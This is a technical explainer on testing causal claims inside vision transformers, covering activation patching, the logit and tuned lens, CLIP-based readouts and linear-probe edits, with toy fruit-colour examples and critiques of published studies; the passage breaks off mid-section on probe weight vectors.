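# Testing causal claims inside vision models with the logit lens, linear probes and distributed alignment search

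## How an image transformer computes, and what a causal claim about it says

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "banana". It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way, and mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network's behaviour through them. Three of the field's methods are best known from work on language models but are now also used on image models. The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate state, linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of the image from such a state, and distributed alignment search learns which part of a state to swap between two images. With any of these methods, a researcher can recover the colour of an object from the middle of a network and still not know whether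 the network uses that information.

Most of this work concerns the vision transformer, or ViT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-B/16 model, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, is small enough that we can follow its computation number by number.

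### From pixels to a class

The network cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch is 16 × 16 pixels and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of 768 numbers called the patch token. The two figures match by coincidence, and the larger ViT-L/16 turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers. The network puts one more vector, the class token ([CLS]), in front of the patch tokens. It starts out the same for every image. The network then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. These embeddings contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches that are close together, or in the same row or column, end up with similar embeddings.

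The 197 tokens now pass through 12 blocks. Write $z_\ell$ for all the tokens after block $\ell$. Each block performs two steps:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) is the only step that moves information between tokens. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per block. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a vector of 64 numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the values. A final matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads into 768 numbers per token. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers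 to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

The plus signs in the two equations matter a good deal for what follows. No layer overwrites a token; each one adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. For the class token, with $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what attention and the MLP contribute in block $\ell$, the whole computation unrolls into a sum of 24 contributions and a starting vector:

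$$z_{12}^{\mathrm{cls}} = z_0^{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \left( a_\ell^{\mathrm{cls}} + m_\ell^{\mathrm{cls}} \right)$$

Since the starting vector is the same for every photograph, whatever the class token holds about this one must have come in through attention.

At the end, the network normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by the class head, a matrix $W$ with one row per class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, $W \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_{12}^{\mathrm{cls}})$ gives 1,000 scores, called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

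The class head does not take the patch tokens as input, so replacing all 196 of them with noise after block 12 would not change the prediction. Yet when Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the class head to these tokens in ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67.04% of them. The tokens therefore contain readable class information that the network cannot use at that point. Here the architecture is enough to show that the information goes unused, but elsewhere in the network it takes experiments to find out whether information is used.

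Convolutional networks, the older design for images, keep their state as a grid with a list of channels at each position. Each channel is the response of one small filter to the neighbourhood of that position, and the same filter runs over the whole image. Pooling steps merge neighbouring positions, so the grid gets coarser with depth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that this design builds locality into every layer, whereas attention in a ViT spans the whole image from the start. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weights over most of the image, while others stayed local. An intervention at one position of an early convolutional layer therefore reaches only a small neighbourhood in the next layer, while an intervention on one patch token can reach all 197 tokens within a block.

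### What changes on the way from language to images

Inside their transformer blocks, a ViT and a language model compute in nearly the same way. They differ at the input and output, and in the direction of attention.

| | Language model | ViT image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary | Continuous pixel values, no vocabulary |
| Output | A score for every possible next token | A score for each of a few fixed classes |
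| Token that yields the prediction | The last one in the text so far | The class token |
| Attention | Left to right | In all directions |
| Where a thing sits | A word often coincides with one token or a few | An object spreads over many patches, and one patch can hold parts of several objects |

The lack of a vocabulary makes a ViT's intermediate states harder to name. Many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so the space has the same meaning at the input and the output. In a ViT, as Vilas and colleagues note, the map from pixels to vectors is unrelated to the map from vectors to classes. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, give the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's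 1,000 classes can serve as a makeshift vocabulary, which includes "goldfinch" but not "yellow".

In a language model, the state at the fifth word depends only on the first five words, which narrows down where its information can have come from. A ViT doesn't give the experimenter this help, because its tokens attend in all directions. Patch tokens also do not go on describing their own patches. Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different image tokens to zero in ViT-B/32, a variant with patches of 32 pixels, and the share of final patch tokens from which they could read the correct class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Most of what the class head can read from a patch token in the last layer therefore depends on other patches. A label such as "the token for the patch with the beak" identifies a position in the grid and gives little assurance about what the token contains.

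### Activation patching

To find out what a network uses, one has to change something inside it and watch the output. In the standard experiment, activation patching, one runs the network on one input and overwrites part of its internal state with the values that part takes on a different input. The first input is called the base and the second the source. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the base the "destination". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the same operation an interchange intervention and propose treating the two names as synonyms, though some researchers also use "activation patching" for other kinds of overwriting.

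The experiment takes three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) lays it out for language models. The first runs the source and saves its internal states. The second runs the base untouched, for comparison. In the third the network processes the base again, but at a chosen layer and token the experimenter writes in the saved value. If $F$ is the network, $h$ the chosen part of its state, $b$ the base and $s$ the source, the quantity of interest is

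$$F(b \,;\, h \leftarrow h(s))$$

which one compares with the ordinary outputs $F(b)$ and $F(s)$.

The experimenter chooses how much of the state to swap, but a large enough swap proves nothing. If all 197 tokens are replaced after any block, the network must return the source's answer, because the later blocks depend on nothing else. The same is true if only the class token is replaced after block 12. A result becomes informative when the swap is small, such as one token or the output of one head.

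Joseph and Nanda made a small swap of this kind. They replaced the output of a single attention head at the class token, and the prediction flipped from tabby cat to Border collie. They list as an open problem whether the head does the same for other images that contain both a cat and a dog. They are right to raise this, because an experiment on one pair of inputs doesn't establish what the head does on others.

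Swaps can also locate information in unexpected places. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a ViT that counts objects. One image contains objects A and B, and the other contains A without B. Patching the middle-layer token of object A from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2. Object A is in both images, so its token must have held information about the rest of the scene. A swap can also miss information if it covers too few tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies models that take an image and a text together, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Swapping only the last token, the usual choice in language models, did not work in these models because the visual information was spread across many image tokens.

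The direction of a swap also determines what it tests. The clean image is the one that produces the behaviour of interest, and the other is the corrupted image. Writing clean values into the corrupted run tests whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while writing corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using a toy circuit in which components A and B feed C. If C requires both, restoring A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C requires only one of them, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still has its clean value.

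Finally, a patch traces only the difference between the two inputs. Patching between images of a yellow lemon and a green lime can show where a network processes whatever distinguishes them. It will miss components that respond to "this is a fruit", however important they are, because their values hardly differ between the images.

### Four claims about colour

"The network represents colour" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. Suppose a ViT sorts photographs of fruit into four classes: lemon, lime, red apple and green apple. Assume for simplicity that lemons and limes have the same shape, so that only colour separates them. A researcher looks at some part of the state after block 6 and might claim, in rising order of strength:

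1. The colour of the fruit can be decoded from this state.
2. Removing colour from this state changes the output.
3. Setting colour to another value changes the output as predicted.
4. The network works out shape and colour as separate quantities and combines the two to pick the class.

The evidence that colour can be decoded from the state is a classifier that predicts it on new images better than a sensible baseline, such as the same kind of classifier fitted to the states of an untrained network. This test never runs blocks 7 to 12, so it cannot show that they use colour. Information that can be decoded may matter little to the network's decision. For example, Vilas and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for the image class at every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, and at some inner layers these decoded the class more accurately than the network's own class head did. But when the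 researchers removed image tokens in order of the classifiers' scores, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision.

Removal needs an intervention that deletes colour and leaves everything else intact. Geiger and colleagues' standard for such erasure is that the ability that depends on the concept should fail while the others survive. The network should start to confuse lemons with limes but still tell lemons from apples. If it confuses all four classes, the experimenter may simply have broken the network. Overwriting a state with zeros runs this risk because it also wipes out shape, position and everything else, and the result may resemble nothing that a real photograph produces. A null result is also weak evidence, because other parts of the network may compensate for what was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models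 that do this when an experimenter disables another head, and in one study they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Even a clean success shows only that the network uses colour and doesn't explain how it uses it.

The claim about setting a value is more demanding, because the researcher has to predict the specific output. Suppose the base image is a yellow lemon and the source is a green apple. If the patch moves only colour, the shape stays that of the lemon and the answer should be "lime", which neither image gives on its own. If the answer is "green apple", the patch moved too much. A lime would be a poor source, because the answer would be "lime" whether the patch carried over colour, the finished class or half the image. The test also needs pairs that match in colour, where the output should not change, and enough pairs to rule out luck. Success does not guarantee that removal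 will have an effect, because two parts of the network may both hold the colour. If either is enough, setting one can work while deleting it does nothing.

The claim about an algorithm covers every variable and the links between them. The researcher writes a high-level causal model, a small explicit program whose variables here are "shape", "colour" and "class", and specifies which part of the network's state corresponds to each variable. The researcher then makes the same interventions on both the program and the network. For example, if the base image is a red apple, and the shape is taken from a lemon and the colour from a green apple, the program outputs "lime", and the network should too. Geiger and colleagues call the share of interventions on which the two agree the interchange intervention accuracy. When the base and source are the same image, this reduces to ordinary accuracy. Ordinary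 accuracy cannot show whether the network implements the algorithm, because a network that had memorised four kinds of fruit, with no separate place for colour, would score just as well.

Complete evidence of this sort requires many tests, even for a toy network. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes in each of four slots, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable therefore gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. The match held on all of them. A real ViT has too many possible input images to test them all, so the researcher draws a sample of bases and sources and reports a percentage. A percentage below 100 means that the algorithm is at best an approximation, whose quality depends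 on which images are in the sample.

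## Reading class predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens is the cheapest of the three methods, since it needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for GPT-2, an early language model. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that turns the last state into one score per word. When nostalgebraist applied this matrix to states from earlier layers, the guesses at the next word moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. For a token's state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the lens is

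$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain where this formula comes from in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The formula for the true output is the same, except that the brackets also contain everything the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero.

For a ViT, the lens uses the class head in place of $W_U$. Vilas and colleagues call this head $E$ (the $W$ in the equations above), so the lens on a token state $x$ is $E \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$. For the class token after block 12, this is the network's output. For any other token state, it is the prediction the network would make if the remaining blocks added nothing and this token replaced the class token.

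The final normalisation is $\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot (x-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training. Vilas and colleagues write their projection as $E \cdot x$, without this step. Leaving it out can change which class ranks first, because $\gamma$ stretches some coordinates more than others and $E\beta$ adds a different constant to each class's score. It also makes scores hard to compare between layers, since a token's vector can grow as the blocks add to it.

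A more basic worry is that the class head was never trained to give sensible answers for patch tokens or earlier layers, because the training loss depends only on the scores from the final layer's class token. It may still give sensible answers there for two reasons, though neither guarantees it. First, what a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. Second, each block applies the same weights to all 197 tokens, so an MLP that adds a "zebra" vector to the class token may add the same vector to a patch token.

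### Class information in the patch tokens

Vilas and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use this approach on ViT classifiers. They compared seven variants on ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the objects, and drew five validation images per class. Their measure is the identifiability score

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and the rank counts from zero. With 1,000 classes, a correct class in 25th place has rank 24 and scores 0.976, while random guessing averages about 0.5. An average score near 1 can therefore hide the fact that the correct class rarely wins. The identifiability rate, the share of patch tokens with a score of exactly 1, is a stricter measure.

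| Variant | Distinguishing feature | Patch tokens in the last block that rank the correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such token (%) | Accuracy of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patches | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | Pre-training with better labels | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
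| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on the CIFAR100 dataset | 90.35 | not given | not given |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | Averages the patch tokens and has no class token | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |

The CIFAR100 model chooses among only 100 classes, so its 90.35% is not comparable with the other rates. The GAP variant is the only one whose head uses the final patch tokens, yet it has the lowest rate. Its head receives their average, so no single token has to rank the right class first. Evidently, a network can use less readable tokens and leave more readable ones unused.

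Vilas and colleagues also point out that more images have at least one token with the correct class than the network classifies correctly. They infer that misclassified images still contain the right answer somewhere. But one correct token is a weak criterion, because ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens, and independent random guesses would include the correct class for about 18% of images.

The average score rises from block to block in all seven variants. In ViT-B/32, tokens on the object reach high scores earlier than tokens on the background, but both score high by the deepest blocks. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applied the logit lens to the class token in ViT-L/16 with 5,000 images and found that the top-ranked class tends to settle first, then the second, and so on down the ranking.

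Vilas and colleagues ran several interventions on ViT-B/32 to find out where the class information in patch tokens comes from. Cutting attention between patch tokens, as described earlier, lowered the rate to about chance. Cutting attention between the patch tokens and the class token left the rate unchanged, so the patch tokens don't copy the answer from the class token. However, the first intervention set most attention weights to zero, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

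A gentler experiment removed tokens from the input after the network had added the position embeddings. Without the background, the share of object tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object, the share for background tokens fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. Since more than a third of background tokens still ranked the correct class first, the network must associate classes with their usual surroundings. These experiments intervene but measure only the lens reading, so they show where the readable information comes from but not whether the class token uses it.

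The lens can also be applied to weights. Each MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed output vectors to a token, and applying the class head to one of these vectors shows which classes it promotes. One vector in block 11 of ViT-B/32 promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. In most variants, the next-to-last MLP layers rely on a few such vectors, as the layer's top class matched a top prediction of one of its five most active vectors in 50 to 70% of cases. Attention layers make weaker class updates, which are spread over more tokens and start in earlier layers.

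Only one of the experiments tests whether what the lens finds matters to the network's output. Vilas and colleagues applied the lens to the class token at each block and computed how the score of the correct class would change if the class token attended more to a given patch. They summed these gradients over blocks and heads to score each patch's importance, then measured the network's accuracy as they removed patches in order of that score. They could remove up to 60% of the least important patches without losing accuracy. Averaged over the whole removal, accuracy was 83.63% when the least important patches went first and 41.28% when the most important went first. An established method by Chefer and colleagues did marginally better on both measures, at 84.54% and 39.29%.

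The linear probes of the previous section, trained on ten images per class, failed by this measure too. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lens ranking came from gradients through the attention weights, while the probe ranking came from how well each token could be decoded. Part of the lens's advantage may therefore come from the gradients. A fairer test would rank the patches by their plain identifiability scores, or take gradients through the probes as well.

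### When the class head misreads a state

Applying the lens to every patch of an image produces a map of class predictions. Joseph and Nanda drew such maps with an emoji for each predicted class. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the lens labelled the cat patches "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet", although nobody had trained the network to separate objects. In the layer-by-layer version, the lens labels the cat as a dog before block 9 and as a cat only before block 10. It labels the centre of a green apple as a bagel, which shows a limitation of using the classes as a makeshift vocabulary. The lens has to return a class even if the state represents something else, such as "round" or "shiny".

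These maps pick out the object in some vision transformers but not in others. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this on dozens of pre-trained models. For each image, it compared the correct class's average score over the object's patches with its average over the background patches, then counted the images in which the object scored higher. For classifiers whose last-layer patch tokens never affect the loss, it used the layer before. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4% for the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a different optimisation procedure, and in 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a small ViT with another training recipe. These last two models still classify accurately, even though in most images the correct class scores no higher on the object than on the background.

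Schaffer and colleagues also prove that training need not favor one kind of map. In their one-block toy transformer, attention multiplies what it passes to the class token by a factor $\alpha$. With suitable weights, the class token's scores are optimal and exactly the same for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \leq -1$. The object's patches score higher on average than the background when $\alpha$ is positive, and lower when it is negative. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the class token's scores. In their experiments with small ViTs on synthetic images, models trained on the same data with different random seeds sometimes had opposite maps.

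A small example shows how the class head can go wrong even when the information is all there. Suppose a state has two numbers and the only classes are lemon and lime. The head's row for "lemon" is $(1, 0)$ and its row for "lime" is $(-1, 0)$, so the second number has no effect on the scores. (I leave out normalisation.) A middle block stores yellow as $(0, 1)$ and green as $(0, -1)$. The lens then gives both classes a score of 0, whichever fruit is in the picture. Now let the later blocks turn the state by a quarter circle:

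$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network classifies the yellow fruit as a lemon and the green one as a lime. Colour determined the output, but the lens did not detect it. It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, where the lens confidently predicts a class that the network does not output. For the state $(3, -1)$, the lens scores lemon at 3 and lime at −3. The later blocks turn this state into $(-1, -3)$, and the network outputs "lime". The large value, now −3, is in the second coordinate, which the head ignores.

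The tuned lens is meant to repair this mismatch. Belrose and colleagues train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which translate its states into the form that the output layer expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The training minimises the divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions, with the rest of the network frozen. In the example above, the lens would learn $A_\ell = R$. Belrose and colleagues found that with the plain lens on the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input word. The tuned lens was less biased and closer to the final output throughout.

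Joseph and Nanda list a tuned lens for ViTs as an open problem. Training one would take little compute, since each matrix for ViT-B/16 has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, entries. It is less clear whether it would help. For image tokens inside language models, *LatentLens* (2026) found that a tuned lens gave little or no gain over the plain logit lens.

A tuned lens can also match the final output more closely without describing the layer more accurately. Suppose limes usually appear among leaves, and an early layer holds information about leaves that the later blocks never use. The tuned lens can learn to predict "lime" from that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the learned translation may hide intermediate steps and produce something that only resembles the model's final answer.

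### From a reading to a causal test

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changes the lens's output, then removed each direction from the model's own state by setting it to its average value. In the language model Pythia 410M, at layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In a further test on a smaller model, they replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another random input, then compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

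The same idea carries over to a ViT. Say the lens on the class token after block 8 favours "lemon" over "lime". The difference between the head's rows for the two classes, weighted by $\gamma$, gives the direction that this reading depends on (apart from the rescaling by $\sigma$ and $\mu$). Let $v$ be that direction, centred and scaled to length 1. Take a base image of a lemon with state $x_b$ and a source image of a lime with state $x_s$, and swap only the part along $v$:

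$$x' = x_b + \big(v \cdot (x_s - x_b)\big)\, v$$

The next step is to run blocks 9 to 12 on the changed state. If the lens reading reflects something the network uses, the gap between the final lemon and lime scores should move in the direction the lens predicts. This should hold across many pairs, and the gap should move more than it does after an equal-sized change in a random direction.

The two-number example would fail this test. Changing its first number from 3 to −3 changes the lens reading from "lemon" to "lime", but the network's answer stays "lime". Changing the second number from −1 to 1 changes the network's answer to "lemon" but leaves the lens reading the same. In a real ViT, a null result would need further checking, because blocks 9 to 12 can restore the base image's class to the class token from the patch tokens.

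A recent claim about robustness was made without such a test. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy photographs, using 10,000 images for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise. ("Adversarial" is used loosely here, since nobody designed the blur to fool the network.) On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 0.649 for the original model to 0.753 for the model fine-tuned on the strongest blur. Training on blur hardly helped with noise, and vice versa.

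Gao and colleagues then applied the lens to the class token at every layer. All the models started with about the same probability for the correct class, but in the mid-to-late layers this probability was higher in the models trained on the strongest corruption. The correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer than in the original model, and this was clearer for blur than for noise. Gao and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind the gain may be in those mid-to-late layers, but say this needs further investigation.

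I don't think the curves can support much of that suggestion. If the class head cannot decode early states in any of the models, the curves will start together no matter which blocks fine-tuning changed. For example, a change in block 2 could produce cleaner patch tokens, but the class would not become readable until the class token used them in block 9. Fine-tuning can also alter the class head, and then the curves for different models are measured with different heads.

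Other evidence is also compatible with a late change. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, trained linear probes throughout pre-trained ViTs and found that deep layers do worse mainly when the test images differ from the pre-training data. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), fine-tuning a ViT-B on the new data removed this effect, and accuracy then rose all the way to the last layers. Fine-tuning therefore changes what one can decode late in the network, but these results again give little evidence about which blocks caused the change.

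A second result from Gao and colleagues doesn't fit easily with the first. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a few active features out of many, on the next-to-last layer. The features of a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar in the fine-tuned model as in the original. If the late layers had learned to undo the blur, the features might be expected to be more similar in the fine-tuned model.

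Grafting would be more conclusive than either measurement. A blurred image would go through blocks 1 to 6 of the fine-tuned model, and all 197 tokens would then pass to blocks 7 to 12 of the original, with the original class head. If accuracy rises from 0.649 to near 0.753, the early blocks are responsible for the gain. If only the reverse graft, with the original early blocks and the fine-tuned late blocks, reaches that accuracy, the late blocks are responsible. Clean photographs provide a control. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on them, so if a graft fails on them, the grafting itself has disrupted the network.

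### Encoders without a class head

Many image encoders, including CLIP's, have no classification head. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, which lets the text encoder take the place of the missing head. A researcher can pass an intermediate image token through CLIP's final projection and compare the result with the text vector for any description, such as "a photo of a lemon" or just "yellow".

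Schaffer and colleagues applied this readout to the patches of more than twenty CLIP-style models. In every model, the background usually matched the object's name better than the object did. For CLIP-B/16, the object scored higher in only 2.0% of images. Anyone who takes a CLIP patch map at face value will therefore usually look for the object in the wrong part of the image.

DINO is harder still, as it learns from images alone and has neither class head nor text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, borrow CLIP's text encoder for it. They extend a method that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt developed for CLIP, which uses the residual stream to write the encoder's final vector $z$ as a sum of contributions $c_i$ from individual attention heads and MLPs. Then they train a linear map $f_i$ for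 each contribution, so that the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I \rVert_F$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could shrink a head's strong response to shape and amplify its weak response to colour, and the head would get the wrong label.

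To check the labels, Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT-B/16, which has a class head. They used that head to find the ten ImageNet classes that best describe each component, then compared them with the ten obtained through CLIP. On average, 18.5% matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with one shared map for all components. The rotation term helps, but agreement is still so low that I would not rely much on the label of any single attention head.

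Intervening on groups of components works better. In the Waterbirds dataset, birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues picked the ten components in each model that responded most to "location" and not to birds, and replaced their contributions with the average over the dataset. As predicted, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose, from 0.800 to 0.911 for DINO and from 0.507 to 0.744 for CLIP. The intervention tests only what the components add directly to the final vector, not their effects through later layers.

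In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) use generated images instead of words to show what a single attention head contributes. They work with a CLIP encoder that already feeds an image generator. To isolate a head, they start from a noise image, add to the head's output a hundred times the difference between its values for the real picture and the noise, and hold every later component at its noise value. They check the resulting images by ablation, overlaying a flower on a photograph and removing the heads whose images showed a flower. This moves the encoder's output back towards its output for the plain photograph, further than removing random heads from the same layers does and nearly as far as removing heads chosen directly for their effect. The generated images themselves call for more caution, since the hundredfold change creates a state that no photograph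 would produce, and the generator may add details of its own.

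## Linear probes and edits along a probe's direction

The logit lens always answers in terms of the network's classes. To look for colour or distance in a ViT, a researcher has to train a separate reader. The usual choice is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a token's state $h$ plus a constant:

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

The ViT stays frozen, and training adjusts only the weight vector $w$ and the bias $b$, which total 769 numbers for ViT-B/16. The prediction is $\hat y$ for a quantity such as distance, while for a yes-or-no property the probe turns $\hat y$ into a probability. Either way, the output depends only on how far the state extends along $w$, the probe direction.

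A probe that uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum can find properties that a linear probe misses, but a more flexible probe can also do more of the computation itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the extreme case of a captioning system in which a language model takes its input from a frozen image encoder. The language model could be called a probe on the encoder, but its ability to write captions clearly comes from its own training.

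### Controls for a probe's score

Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The most common check is the baseline described earlier, the same probe on a network with random weights. That network's states still depend on the pixels and on each patch's position, so the probe has to score higher on the trained network to give evidence of learning.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed for language models in 2019, test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels. The experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same probe on them. For a ViT, one could assign each of the 196 grid positions a random value that stays the same in every image. A linear probe may well succeed at this, because the 196 position embeddings are normally linearly independent in 768 dimensions, so for any pattern of values over the grid there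 is a $w$ that fits it.

In indoor photographs, surfaces at the bottom of the frame tend to be closer to the camera than those at the top, so a distance probe can learn the average distance at each position and apply it to every photograph. A position-only baseline measures how accurate such predictions are. For each grid position, it predicts the average distance at that position in the training images, without using a network.

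### Editing a state along the probe direction

None of these controls runs the rest of the network, so the next step is to edit the state and let the later blocks continue from there. Let $\hat w = w / \lVert w \rVert$ be the probe direction scaled to length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the states on the base and the source. Three edits are common:

| Edit | Formula | Effect on the component along $\hat w$ |
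|---|---|---|
| Projecting out | $h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$ | Becomes zero |
| Adding | $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$ | Rises by $\alpha$ |
| Swapping | $h' = h_b + \big(\hat w \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,\hat w$ | Takes the source's value |

The swap works as it did for the logit lens, but along a probe direction, and it takes the new value from a real image. When adding a multiple of the direction, the experimenter has to choose $\alpha$, and a large enough $\alpha$ will change almost any output. Projecting out sets the component to zero, which isn't a neutral value. If the component lies between 4 and 6 for all ordinary photographs, zero is outside its normal range, and setting the component to its average of 5 is safer.

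The best-known early edits of this kind were made to OthelloGPT, an 8-layer transformer that Li and colleagues built in 2022. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. The transcripts didn't show the board, but the model's states contain the positions of the pieces. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes can decode these positions if the labels are "current player" and "opponent" instead of black and white. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recount this history and test the edits again on 1,000 held-out samples. To change the piece on one square, they added the probe's weight vector for the new piece to the model's state in every layer. The model's predictions then matched the legal moves for the changed board with almost no errors.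 They tried ten edit strengths for each sample, so a single fixed strength might work less well.

The Othello result is convincing because the rules of the game determine how the model's output should change after an edit. No such rules determine how an image classifier's predicted class should change when an object is farther away, so the experimenter needs another basis for predicting the effect of an edit.

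### The best decoder can be the wrong direction to edit

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the state moves when the property changes. Researchers who add a probe's weights to a state assume that the two directions are the same. In the paper's simplest example, one measurement channel contains a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance.

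The same arithmetic works for fruit. Let $c$ be how yellow a fruit is and $n$ the yellow tint of the lamp above it. The first number in the state measures the yellow light from the fruit, and the second measures the yellow light from a white wall behind it:

$$h_1 = c + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

If the lamp's tint varies independently of the fruit, the best linear probe for $c$ has the weights $w = (1, -1)$, because $h_1 - h_2$ is exactly $c$. Although $h_2$ contains no information about the fruit, its weight is as large as that of $h_1$ because it cancels the tint in $h_1$. When the fruit gets yellower and the lamp stays the same, only $h_1$ changes, so the direction that encodes $c$ is $a = (1, 0)$.

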